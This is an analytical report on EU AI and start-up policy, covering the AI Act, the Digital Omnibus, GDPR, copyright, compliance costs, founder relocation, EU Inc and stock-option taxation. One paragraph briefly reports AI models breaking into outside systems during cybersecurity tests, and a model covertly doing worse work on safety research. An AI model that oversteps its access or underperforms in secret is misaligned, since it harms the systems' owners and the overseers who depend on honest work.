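The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates others heavily and leaves most alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as surgical robots.

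Software for sorting job applications is on the list, so a company that sells it must identify and reduce the risks to applicants, check its training data for errors and bias, and test the software's accuracy and security. It must also write technical documentation and design the software to keep logs and let a person overrule it. The company needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Before the first sale, it must check its own compliance (some other systems need an outside inspector) and register the software in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

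The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Mistral's. Their developers must document the model, provide information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training data summary.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An H100 chip might perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about seven million chip-hours and cost €14 million at €2 an hour. Few European companies spend this much on one training run,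 and those that do can usually afford safety testers.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-made content by older systems |
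| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, a European start-up with a high-risk product still has a year or more before its main duties begin, while the developers of the largest models already have to comply with theirs.

### What the first Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Its AI part, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in products by a year.

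The delay was hard to avoid. Companies usually show that they comply with a law of this kind by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that EU law accepts as proof. According to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up enforcement authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet obligations before anyone could tell them how.

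The new dates may matter long after they pass, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its date stays exempt until the developer significantly changes its design. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years. AI products change often, so many exemptions will probably end soon, though that depends on how regulators define a significant change. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

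Small companies get some relief from the rules. Firms with fewer than 250 employees, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750, may use a short documentation form that the Commission still has to write. Firms with fewer than 250 employees may also simplify parts of their quality management, which only firms with fewer than ten could do before. But many firms partly owned by another company do not qualify, so a start-up could lose this relief by selling a quarter of its shares to an industrial partner.

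For most breaches, a small mid-cap now faces the lower of the two maximum fines. If its turnover is €100 million, its highest possible fine falls from €15 million to €3 million.

These thresholds exclude some successful scale-ups, which are among the companies the signatories most want to help. A company no longer counts as a small mid-cap if it exceeds both €150 million in turnover and €129 million in assets. ElevenLabs, which raised $500 million in February, probably exceeds both, which would make it ineligible for the relief.

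Other changes are more technical:

- Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.
- Machinery makers will follow AI requirements in machinery law instead of applying two laws.
- Companies must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- Developers of all AI systems may, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

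Parliament and governments also made some rules stricter. They added the ban on sexual images and gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties, but for a company like Mistral, dealing with one regulator instead of 27 may be the most useful simplification in the package.

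Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The changes are mostly cosmetic for large developers, because the core duties are the same and only start later. The shorter forms could save a firm with 50 employees real money, though nobody will know how much until the Commission publishes them. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry found the effort too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

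### The personal-data part is still a proposal

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, including names and comments on public web pages. Developers cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so most rely on "legitimate interest". This ground applies if the developer has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and has interests that are not outweighed by those of the people concerned. Lawyers disagree about when AI training passes this test.

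The Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Governments opposed this in the spring, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October 2026, they had included a version of the clause in their position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this ground, so the clause would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour.

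The Commission made a more radical proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken some datasets outside the GDPR altogether. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments rejected this and kept the existing definition, as the EU's data-protection authorities had urged. Governments would instead add rules on pseudonymised data, where codes replace names, and allow some use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards.

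None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with governments only after that, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. A start-up that chooses its training data in 2027 should probably plan for the current rules to apply.

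The Commission is also adding rules while it simplifies old ones. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative design and similar practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations. But the proposal would also replace 27 national versions of an older consumer law with one EU regulation, a simplification that growing companies might want. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). The letter's "binding simplification" could mean either fewer duties or more uniform ones.

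### What does compliance cost?

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's compliance costs comes from a study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021). For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, they added up the cost of staff time for five groups of duties and got €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

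In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission assumed that companies would do part of this work anyway and expected a cost of €6,000–7,000 per system, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking compliance. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a newer, higher range of €23,850–40,400 for certain systems. All the 2021 figures are forecasts based on a draft law, and no company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so actual costs could easily be half or double.

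Compliance costs take a much larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Suppose a ten-person start-up spends €1 million a year and has one high-risk product. The duties and a new quality management system would take 22–36% of its first-year budget, based on figures from Renda and colleagues. A company that spends €100 million a year would need less than 0.4% of its budget for the same work. The 36% figure is close to the worst case, because the start-up can simplify its quality management under the Omnibus and might already have such a system if it sells medical software.

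Some much larger estimates come from misusing the same numbers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It applied the 17% to nearly all AI spending, although Renda and colleagues expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk.

Surveys mostly measure what companies fear. In 2022 the German appliedAI initiative asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. Half expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. A third thought their own systems would be high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5–15%. The start-ups chose whether to take part, so worried ones probably answered more often, and those considering a move may not go through with it.

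A second appliedAI study, from 2023, classified 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. That 40% is perhaps the best evidence against the Act as first written. A company that can't tell whether a law applies has to pay a lawyer or take a risk, even if it turns out to have no obligations. Clearer guidance would spare companies that expense or risk without removing any protection.

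*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the whole Digital Omnibus would save companies €5 billion by 2029. The EU has more than 30 million companies, so this is around €150 each on average. Data-heavy companies would save more, but even the full €5 billion is less than 2% of the planned increase in spending by four American technology companies from 2025 to 2026.

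### What happened after the GDPR?

Economists have studied the GDPR more thoroughly than the AI Act because the GDPR has been in force longer. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to American technology firms, European ones had about 18% fewer deals and raised about 40% less per deal. The study covered only the first few months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act. The differences could also have had other causes.

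Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. But most of the apps that disappeared had few users, and Google was also removing poor-quality apps at the time. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since a few of the apps that were never released might have become successful.

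Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is the most relevant of the three studies for AI, because it measures computing directly and covers a longer period. It doesn't count the benefit to people when companies stopped keeping data about them, although deleting unnecessary data was one of the law's purposes.

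The GDPR also seems to have helped large firms at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google or Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

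Together, these studies make it likely that the GDPR reduced data use and investment in small technology firms, at least for a while. None of them covers companies that train large AI models, so they support the signatories' general complaint better than any specific claim about AI.

### Does regulation explain the gap?

American companies have to follow the AI Act and the GDPR when they sell in Europe, so the rules do not give them a simple advantage there. But they can grow large at home first and then spread the cost of European compliance over many more customers, while a European start-up usually has to bear it when it is still small. American developers also face more regulation at home than they used to. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will add similar duties in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York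 RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Britain and Japan provide a rough test of how much regulation matters. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, though its data-protection law resembles the GDPR. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright rules for AI training since 2019. Neither country has a domestically owned company among the leading model developers. Much of Google DeepMind is in London, but DeepMind has been American-owned since 2014. If regulation were the main obstacle, lighter rules should have helped these countries more.

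The legal scholar Anu Bradford makes a similar case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She blames Europe's fragmented market, thin capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and shortage of skilled immigrants. Her account fits the fivefold gap in AI investment between American and European companies, which is larger than any plausible cost of compliance.

Regulation and market size are partly the same problem, however. If 27 national authorities interpret a rule differently, a company in Vienna has to check the law again before it sells in Lisbon. The signatories demand a 28th regime and common stock-option rules to reduce this kind of fragmentation. Rules can also delay products for European users. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, and blamed regulation for the delay.

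Capital and market size therefore probably explain most of the gap in large models, where costs run to billions. Regulation may matter more for a small company that makes medical or hiring software, because it needs much less capital and more of the rules apply to it.

### Who may use public data?

The signatories make two requests about data. One concerns open data, which its owners have released for reuse, such as weather records or parliamentary debates. Governments can pay for more of it without taking away anyone's rights. The other is for "legal certainty" on reusing "publicly available data", which is anything a person can see online, including novels, news photographs and old forum posts. Here developers' interests conflict with other people's.

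EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Universities, research institutes, libraries and museums may copy works they can lawfully access if the copying is for scientific research, and the copyright owners cannot opt out. Companies may also copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the owner must opt out in a form that machines can read. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

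Parliament and governments wrote the exceptions in 2019, before chatbots made training data a public issue, and courts are still working out what they mean. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that an ordinary sentence on a website might count as a machine-readable reservation. In 2025 the appeals court took a stricter view of a reservation from 2021. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word. The judges treated the lyrics stored in a model as copies that the exception did not cover.

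So the law is uncertain, which a large company can handle more easily than a start-up. American law isn't obviously clearer. It relies on "fair use", which judges decide case by case. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Japan's rule is clearer and more favourable to developers.

Authors object that the opt-out makes them, rather than AI developers, responsible for protecting their work. A novelist can reserve the rights on her own website but not on the hundreds of other sites that quote or pirate the book. She also can't remove the book from a model that a company has already trained. Many authors want developers to ask first and pay, especially when the model can produce competing texts. Developers reply that they can't negotiate separately with millions of owners, and that only the richest companies could afford the licences. Both sides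 are partly right. Collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many authors, might reduce the problem, as it did for music on the radio.

A common technical standard for opt-outs, with a public register of reserved works, would help both developers and authors at low cost. Developers could check the register automatically, and authors could reserve a work once instead of on every site. The standard would give the signatories much of the certainty they want, though it would leave open how much authors should earn. The letter's passage on data mentions privacy and security but not authors.

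### The case against loosening the rules further

Privacy groups object most strongly to the legitimate-interest clause. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian group noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use almost anything they have collected, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. noyb also says the clause treats a company's interest as outweighing people's rights and adds no real safeguard. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that such a rule in an earlier draft risked creating a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse.

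noyb's reading is probably too strong. The clause still refers to the GDPR's ordinary legitimate-interest test, and people could still object to the use of their data. But that right is weak in practice, because few people know which developers hold their data, and a developer cannot easily remove one person from a finished model. noyb also writes that Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against the whole position. Both could be true, since the objections Rudl mentions concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

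Critics also object to deregulation on economic grounds. In June 2026, Check My Ads (2026), Bits of Freedom and other groups wrote to governments, arguing that deregulation would strengthen the companies that already dominate. noyb adds that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to benefit as much as American ones. In Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), Robin Berjon argues that markets without clear and predictable rules favour established companies, which can absorb uncertainty.

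In 2018, however, websites dropped small suppliers when the rules became stricter. Whether looser rules help newcomers probably depends on which data they open up. Easier use of public web pages helps newcomers because anyone can collect them. But only Google and Meta hold two decades of their users' messages and searches, so they would benefit from easier use of that data. Parliament could limit the clause to public data, or make it stricter for very large platforms, with little loss to European start-ups.

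Supporters of the clause make a fair point about legal certainty. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) backed both the legitimate-interest rule and an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in training sets. Without the exception, one public forum post about someone's illness could in theory make a huge dataset unlawful. No developer can find every such sentence, so requiring developers to do so would mainly punish companies that admit the problem.

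The European Trade Union Institute thinks the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, Turki reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (November 2026). Uber drivers have used one of these rights, the GDPR's right of access, to find out how the company treats them. The Commission did not fully assess the proposal's effects before making it. This is a good reason to negotiate the personal-data part more slowly than the AI part, where the approaching deadline left little time.

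Safety researchers worry more about the rules for the most capable models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to a Forbes Australia article on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Other problems have already happened. Anthropic disclosed between July and September that its models had broken into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

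These cases make it harder to argue for weakening the duties to test models and report incidents, but they have little bearing on how much paperwork a maker of exam software should have to do. The Omnibus left the duties for the largest models almost unchanged, and the signatories do not ask to remove them. Europe could therefore ease the rules for small companies and stay strict with the few that train the most powerful models. One difficulty is that dangerous models may fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can adjust the threshold but would have to do so in time.

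### Catching up while others ask to slow down

The signatories describe AI as a race and a "heavyweight fight", but in the same months some of the leaders in that race asked governments to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

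Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Trump adviser David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shield themselves from competitors. His suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown hurts a leading company less than one trying to catch up. But Amodei's rules would burden the leaders most at first, and the employees who signed in July have no obvious commercial reason to want a slower industry.

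A slowdown that made American companies wait between generations of models would give European ones more time to build data centres and recruit staff, but a delay of two or three months would not close the gap. Most of what the signatories want, such as easier company formation or public orders for translation software, has almost nothing to do with the dangers Amodei describes.

The conflict is over frontier models. A publicly funded European frontier developer would be another party that has to agree to any limits. It could also weaken the case for restraint, since Americans who oppose limits already point to China and could then point to Europe too. But it would give Europe more influence over an international agreement. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If Europe only buys models, it would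 have little to offer in such talks except access to its market.

The signatories devote one sentence of their chapter on simplification to safety and rights: "We must always protect human safety and fundamental rights." In the next sentence, they warn against burying innovators in bureaucracy. Some signatories probably see no contradiction because they don't fear an AI takeover. LeCun, for example, has argued for years that predictions of one are badly exaggerated. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading AI companies.

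The signatories could have addressed this disagreement without settling it. They could have asked that any frontier model built with EU money undergo independent testing before release, which would cost little compared with training the model. Their chapters on investment and institutes contain no such condition.

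## Why do European start-ups move to the United States, and what would keep them?

Fewer than one in twenty European start-ups with venture capital (money from investors who buy shares in young, risky companies) move abroad. Among the most successful, the share has been closer to three in ten. The signatories' complaint that too many founders go to America therefore fits the companies Europe would most like to keep fairly well, but not the typical start-up.

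### How many leave?

*New evidence on startup relocation*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that 3.3–4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate, compared with 0.3–0.5% of comparable firms without it. Most of those that move go to the United States, often in their first years. Software companies and others with few physical assets move more often than manufacturers.

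Politicians usually quote higher figures from Mario Draghi's 2024 report. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) repeats them: about 10% of EU scale-ups relocate, around 85% of those to the United States, and nearly 30% of European "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021.

A large share of Europe's unicorns can move even if few of its start-ups do. Suppose that 38 of 1,000 start-ups with venture capital move, and that ten of the 1,000 become unicorns, three of them after moving. Then 3.8% of the start-ups have left, compared with 30% of the unicorns. In this example, a company that moves is about eleven times as likely to become a unicorn as one that stays. American money and customers may have made the movers successful, or American investors may have chosen the companies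 that were already the best. Relocation counts can't separate the two explanations, so they don't show how many more large companies Europe would have if none left.

*Where Are Unicorns Founded & Where Do They Move To?* (Fahimi, 2022) gives a much lower figure because it counts unicorns worldwide. It compares where they were founded with where they had their headquarters, and finds that 4.1% had moved. Most unicorns are American or Chinese and had little reason to leave, so the rate for Europe could still be high.

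The signatories say founders move "during subsequent financing rounds". The JRC finding suggests that many move early, when they are raising a few million euros rather than hundreds of millions. A presentation by the EIB Institute (2024) says that EU firms relocate more often than American or British ones, and that comparable, objective data on their reasons is hard to get.

### What does it mean to move?

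Usually little more than the legal headquarters moves. In the standard method, which lawyers call a "flip", the founders set up a corporation in Delaware, whose company law most venture investors know. Shareholders then exchange their shares in the European company for shares in the new one. The European company becomes a subsidiary but keeps its staff and office, and American investors buy shares in the parent. Tax authorities may treat the exchange as a sale, which gets expensive once the shares are valuable, so founders have a good reason to flip early or to start in Delaware.

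The JRC found that 97% of the venture-backed companies that relocated kept operations at home. An older study, Mind the Bridge's *Scaleup Migration?*, calls such firms "dual companies" and estimates that they made up about 14% of European scale-ups. All the firms interviewed for the EIB study kept their research and engineering in the EU, according to Science|Business' *Targeted tax incentives and labour reform*. They were happy with Europe's engineers but short of salespeople and of managers who had already built a large company. American investors' demands sometimes trigger the move, according to a summary by ERA Portal Austria (2026).

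These statistics could easily miss ElevenLabs, whose co-founder Mati Staniszewski signed the letter. Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski, school friends from Warsaw, founded the company in 2022. Their first outside investors, who put in about $2 million, included Credo Ventures from Prague and Concept Ventures from London. In June 2023 the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz co-led a $19 million round. American investors have led every large round since, including the $500 million round that Sequoia Capital led in February 2026. The parent company, ElevenLabs Inc., is a Delaware corporation with offices in cities including London, New York and Warsaw.

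ElevenLabs seems to have been legally an American company almost from the start, so it doesn't count as a relocation. Relocation counts also leave out other founders who start their companies in the United States, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for them. Europe therefore probably loses more headquarters than the 3–4% that JRC measured.

Europe loses fewer jobs than either figure suggests, because engineers in Warsaw pay Polish taxes whoever owns the parent company. It mainly loses control and part of the profits. An American export order like the one in June 2026 could apply to ElevenLabs through its parent, wherever its engineers work.

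### What would a 28th regime change?

A founder in Munich can already sell software in all 27 member states, but to hire people or open offices abroad she often needs a branch or subsidiary in each country. She has to choose among unfamiliar company forms, pay for certified translations, in some countries see a notary, and register with the tax and social security offices. The European Office of Cyprus's *EU Inc. proposal for unlocking the full potential of the Single Market* repeats the Commission's count of 27 legal systems and more than 60 company forms, and its view that this complexity can delay a new company by weeks or months. Fundraising in Germany is also cumbersome, because a notary has to read the contract aloud when shares in an ordinary private company change hands.

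The European Commission proposed its 28th regime, EU Inc, on 18 March 2026. Founders could register a company online in any member state within 48 hours for less than €100, and authorities would share its details instead of asking for them again. Owners could also transfer shares without a compulsory intermediary, according to the Commission's *EU Inc*. The proposal also contains an EU-wide stock option plan, a quick procedure for closing solvent companies and a simplified one for winding up insolvent start-ups, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

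Even in March, the Commission left employment, social and tax law to the member states. An EU Inc with staff in Munich and Lisbon would still run two payrolls and follow two sets of dismissal rules. National courts would hear its disputes, although some founders had wanted an EU-level court (Schaefer, 2026, *The EU's 28th Regime moves closer to becoming law*).

On 23 October, governments adopted a position that removed several of the parts founders valued most (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026).

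| | Commission, March 2026 | Governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Online, 48 hours, under €100 | Online, two days, at most €100 |
| Register | One central EU register | 27 national registers |
| Country of registration | Founder's choice | Founder's choice, but national authorities may challenge it |
| Insolvency | Simpler common procedure for start-ups | National law |
| Tax on stock options | Deferred | Deferred only for companies below a size limit |

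On 19 November, a day after The54 released their letter, two start-up coalitions asked the Commission to withdraw the bill. IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026) reports that more than 26,000 people support the coalitions' campaign, and that the coalitions expect further talks to dilute the bill even more. The word "true" in the letter's demand for a "true 28th regime" fits this complaint. But if the letter dates from 15 October, the signatories wrote it before governments had formally adopted their position, so they were probably reacting to drafts.

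The signatories define a true regime as one in which a company can "operate under one set of rules in every member state". Read literally, this goes further than both the Commission's original proposal and American law. A Delaware corporation with staff in Texas and California has to register in both states and follow two sets of tax and employment rules. But Delaware gives it one body of company law, a specialist court and contracts that investors' lawyers already know. Bankruptcy law is federal, so a lender in New York knows roughly what to expect if a company in Ohio fails.

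The government version of EU Inc falls short mainly in what it offers investors. Saving a few thousand euros on registration will not keep a founder in Europe. An American fund willing to invest in any Delaware company might still need a Portuguese lawyer to check the register and a Portuguese insolvency expert to price the risk before it invested in an EU Inc registered in Portugal. Restoring the central register and the insolvency chapter would help founders more than making registration even faster.

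The proposal may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission chose a procedure in which governments decide by majority, while most EU tax law requires unanimity. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that creating a new European type of cooperative, which left national company laws unchanged, required unanimity too. That is probably one reason why EU Inc would be part of each country's national law. *A closer look at… Draft Report of the JURI Committee Rapporteur*, from the insolvency specialists' association INSOL Europe, argues that the chosen legal basis tests the limits of the EU's powers and raises questions of legal certainty for companies that opt in. A court case over whether the company form is valid would be unwelcome to investors who want predictability.

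The Commission wanted agreement on the bill in 2026, but that looks very unlikely. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) already described it as difficult in late October. Science|Business' *MEPs back 28th regime proposal* reports that Parliament backed the idea by 492 votes to 144 in January, but Parliament must still adopt a position on the bill itself before talks with governments can begin. A plenary vote was tentatively scheduled for 12 November, but EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for that session doesn't list it among the main votes, and neither does the EPRS summary of the next session.

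Earlier attempts are not encouraging. The EU has had a European company form, the Societas Europaea, since 2004, but it requires €120,000 of capital and is used mostly by large firms such as Airbus, BASF and SAP. The Commission proposed a version for small companies in 2008 but gave up on it a few years later because governments could not agree.

### Would EU Inc weaken workers' rights?

Trade unions fear that companies will register wherever employees have the fewest rights, and they worry most about employee seats on company boards. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board once a company has more than 500 staff, and half once it has more than 2,000. Under the governments' text, the rules of the country of registration would generally apply, and each government could decide whether to count thresholds reached in another country. Esther Lynch, who leads the European Trade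 Union Confederation, called this "a loophole factory for multinationals", according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026).

The Commission replies that EU Inc does not affect labour law. Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) reports that unions think this pledge leaves loopholes, and that lawmakers disagree on how to close them. The unions have a point, since workers' board seats often depend on company law, which EU Inc would replace. Any company could use the new form, including one with 20,000 employees.

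The conflict seems easier to solve than the debate makes it look. Very few start-ups have 500 employees in Germany, so a rule that gives workers the board seats they would have in the country where they work would barely affect young companies. It would also remove most of the incentive for large companies to register wherever the rules are weakest. Germany's cabinet backed a bill in November that would do roughly this for German staff (Bologa, 2026, *Europe's EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble*). But if each of the 27 governments writes its own version, founders will again have to check every country's law.

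Notaries also oppose the proposal. According to Bologa, they would lose business, but they also argue that registration without their checks would invite fraud. Britain's experience supports their warning about fraud. For years anyone could set up a British company online for £12 with hardly any identity check, and money launderers did so in large numbers. Britain began to require identity checks in late 2025 but kept online registration, so Europe could probably have fast registration and reliable registers without sending every founder to a notary.

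### Taxing one engineer's stock options

Start-ups that can't match Google's salaries offer employees a share of the company's future value. An engineer might join a start-up and receive options to buy 10,000 shares at €1 each. Four years later, the shares are worth €11 each, and she exercises the options, paying €10,000 for shares worth €110,000. Nobody will buy them from her yet because the company is private. Two years after that, a larger firm buys the company for €21 a share.

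Ireland normally taxes the €100,000 paper gain as pay when she exercises her options, at about 52% in income tax and social charges at top rates. It taxes the later gain at 33% when she sells the shares. Estonia taxes nothing at exercise if she has held the options for at least three years, then taxes the whole gain at 22% when she sells. These are 2025 rates, and the calculation leaves out small allowances and a special Irish scheme for some smaller companies.

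| | Ireland | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at exercise | €52,000 | €0 |
| Tax at sale | €33,000 | €44,000 |
| Total tax on a gain of €200,000 | €85,000 | €44,000 |
| Money lost if the company fails after she exercises | €62,000 | €10,000 |

The last row shows why founders complain so much about timing. In Ireland the engineer needs €62,000 in cash for shares that she can't sell and that may become worthless. She could wait to exercise her options until someone buys the company, but many option contracts give employees who resign only about 90 days, so changing jobs can force the decision. Belgium normally taxes options even earlier, when the employee receives them.

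The Commission wants EU Inc employees to pay tax on their shares only when they sell them. Bloomberg Tax's *EU Parliament Wants Greater Role for Tax in 'EU Inc.' Bill* (2026) describes this deferral as the bill's one tax measure. Employees would have the money when the tax was due, but governments would keep their own rates, so the amount would still differ between countries. Deferral could even raise it. If Ireland taxed the whole €200,000 as pay at the time of sale, the engineer would owe €104,000 instead of €85,000. The letter's phrase "harmonised treatment" could mean the same timing or the same amount of tax, and governments are much further from accepting the same amount.

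They have already limited the first. Their October text would allow deferral only if the company has fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover when it issues the options. Some AI companies would reach the turnover limit early because they earn a lot with few staff. Lovable, for example, passed $200 million in annualised revenue about two years after its founding, with far fewer than 750 employees.

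Still, early employees take the most risk, and they would keep their deferral even if the company later outgrew the limit. The limit is a nuisance for scale-ups that recruit experienced managers from America, but it doesn't ruin the scheme. Governments also have a reason to be careful, because an engineer who defers her tax in Dublin and moves to Dubai before the sale may never pay Irish tax on work she did in Ireland.

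Unions object that companies use options to cut wages. Some do, and most options end up worthless because most start-ups fail. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, Parliament's draft report describes options as a complement to fair wages and would add a plan that gives staff shares directly. The United States also taxes many ordinary options when employees exercise them, so tax alone can't explain why engineers prefer American start-ups.

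### Why don't pension funds and insurers invest more?

The EU's insurers hold roughly €10 trillion, and its workplace pension funds a little under €3 trillion. If they put an extra 0.5% of this into venture and growth funds, they would invest another €65 billion. Spread over ten years, that would pay for a dozen or more rounds a year the size of ElevenLabs' latest one. The money would help such companies a great deal, but it would not close the gap with American spending.

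Europeans save a lot, but much of their retirement income never passes through an investment fund. In Germany, France and Italy, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so most of the money is paid out immediately instead of being invested. Draghi's report, which counted more than workplace funds, put pension assets at 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the United States. More than half of the EU's workplace pension money is Dutch. A Polish or Portuguese founder can therefore expect little investment from her own country's pension funds, whatever rules the EU changes.

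Large funds also struggle with small investments. Suppose a pension fund with €200 billion wants to place 0.5%, or €1 billion, in European venture funds that average €150 million each. If it won't own more than 10% of any fund, it has to choose and supervise 67 of them. Buying one office tower or a package of government bonds would take far less work. American venture funds have longer track records and are bigger, so they can accept larger investments.

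Rules play a smaller part. An insurer must hold its own capital against the risk that investments lose value. For €100 million of shares in unlisted companies, the standard EU formula requires €49 million before adjustments, or €39 million if the insurer invests through certain European funds. Shares that qualify as long-term holdings require only €22 million, and revised rules make it easier to qualify from January 2027. Pension funds mostly follow a "prudent person" rule, which requires managers to invest sensibly in members' interests but lets them decide how much risk is sensible.

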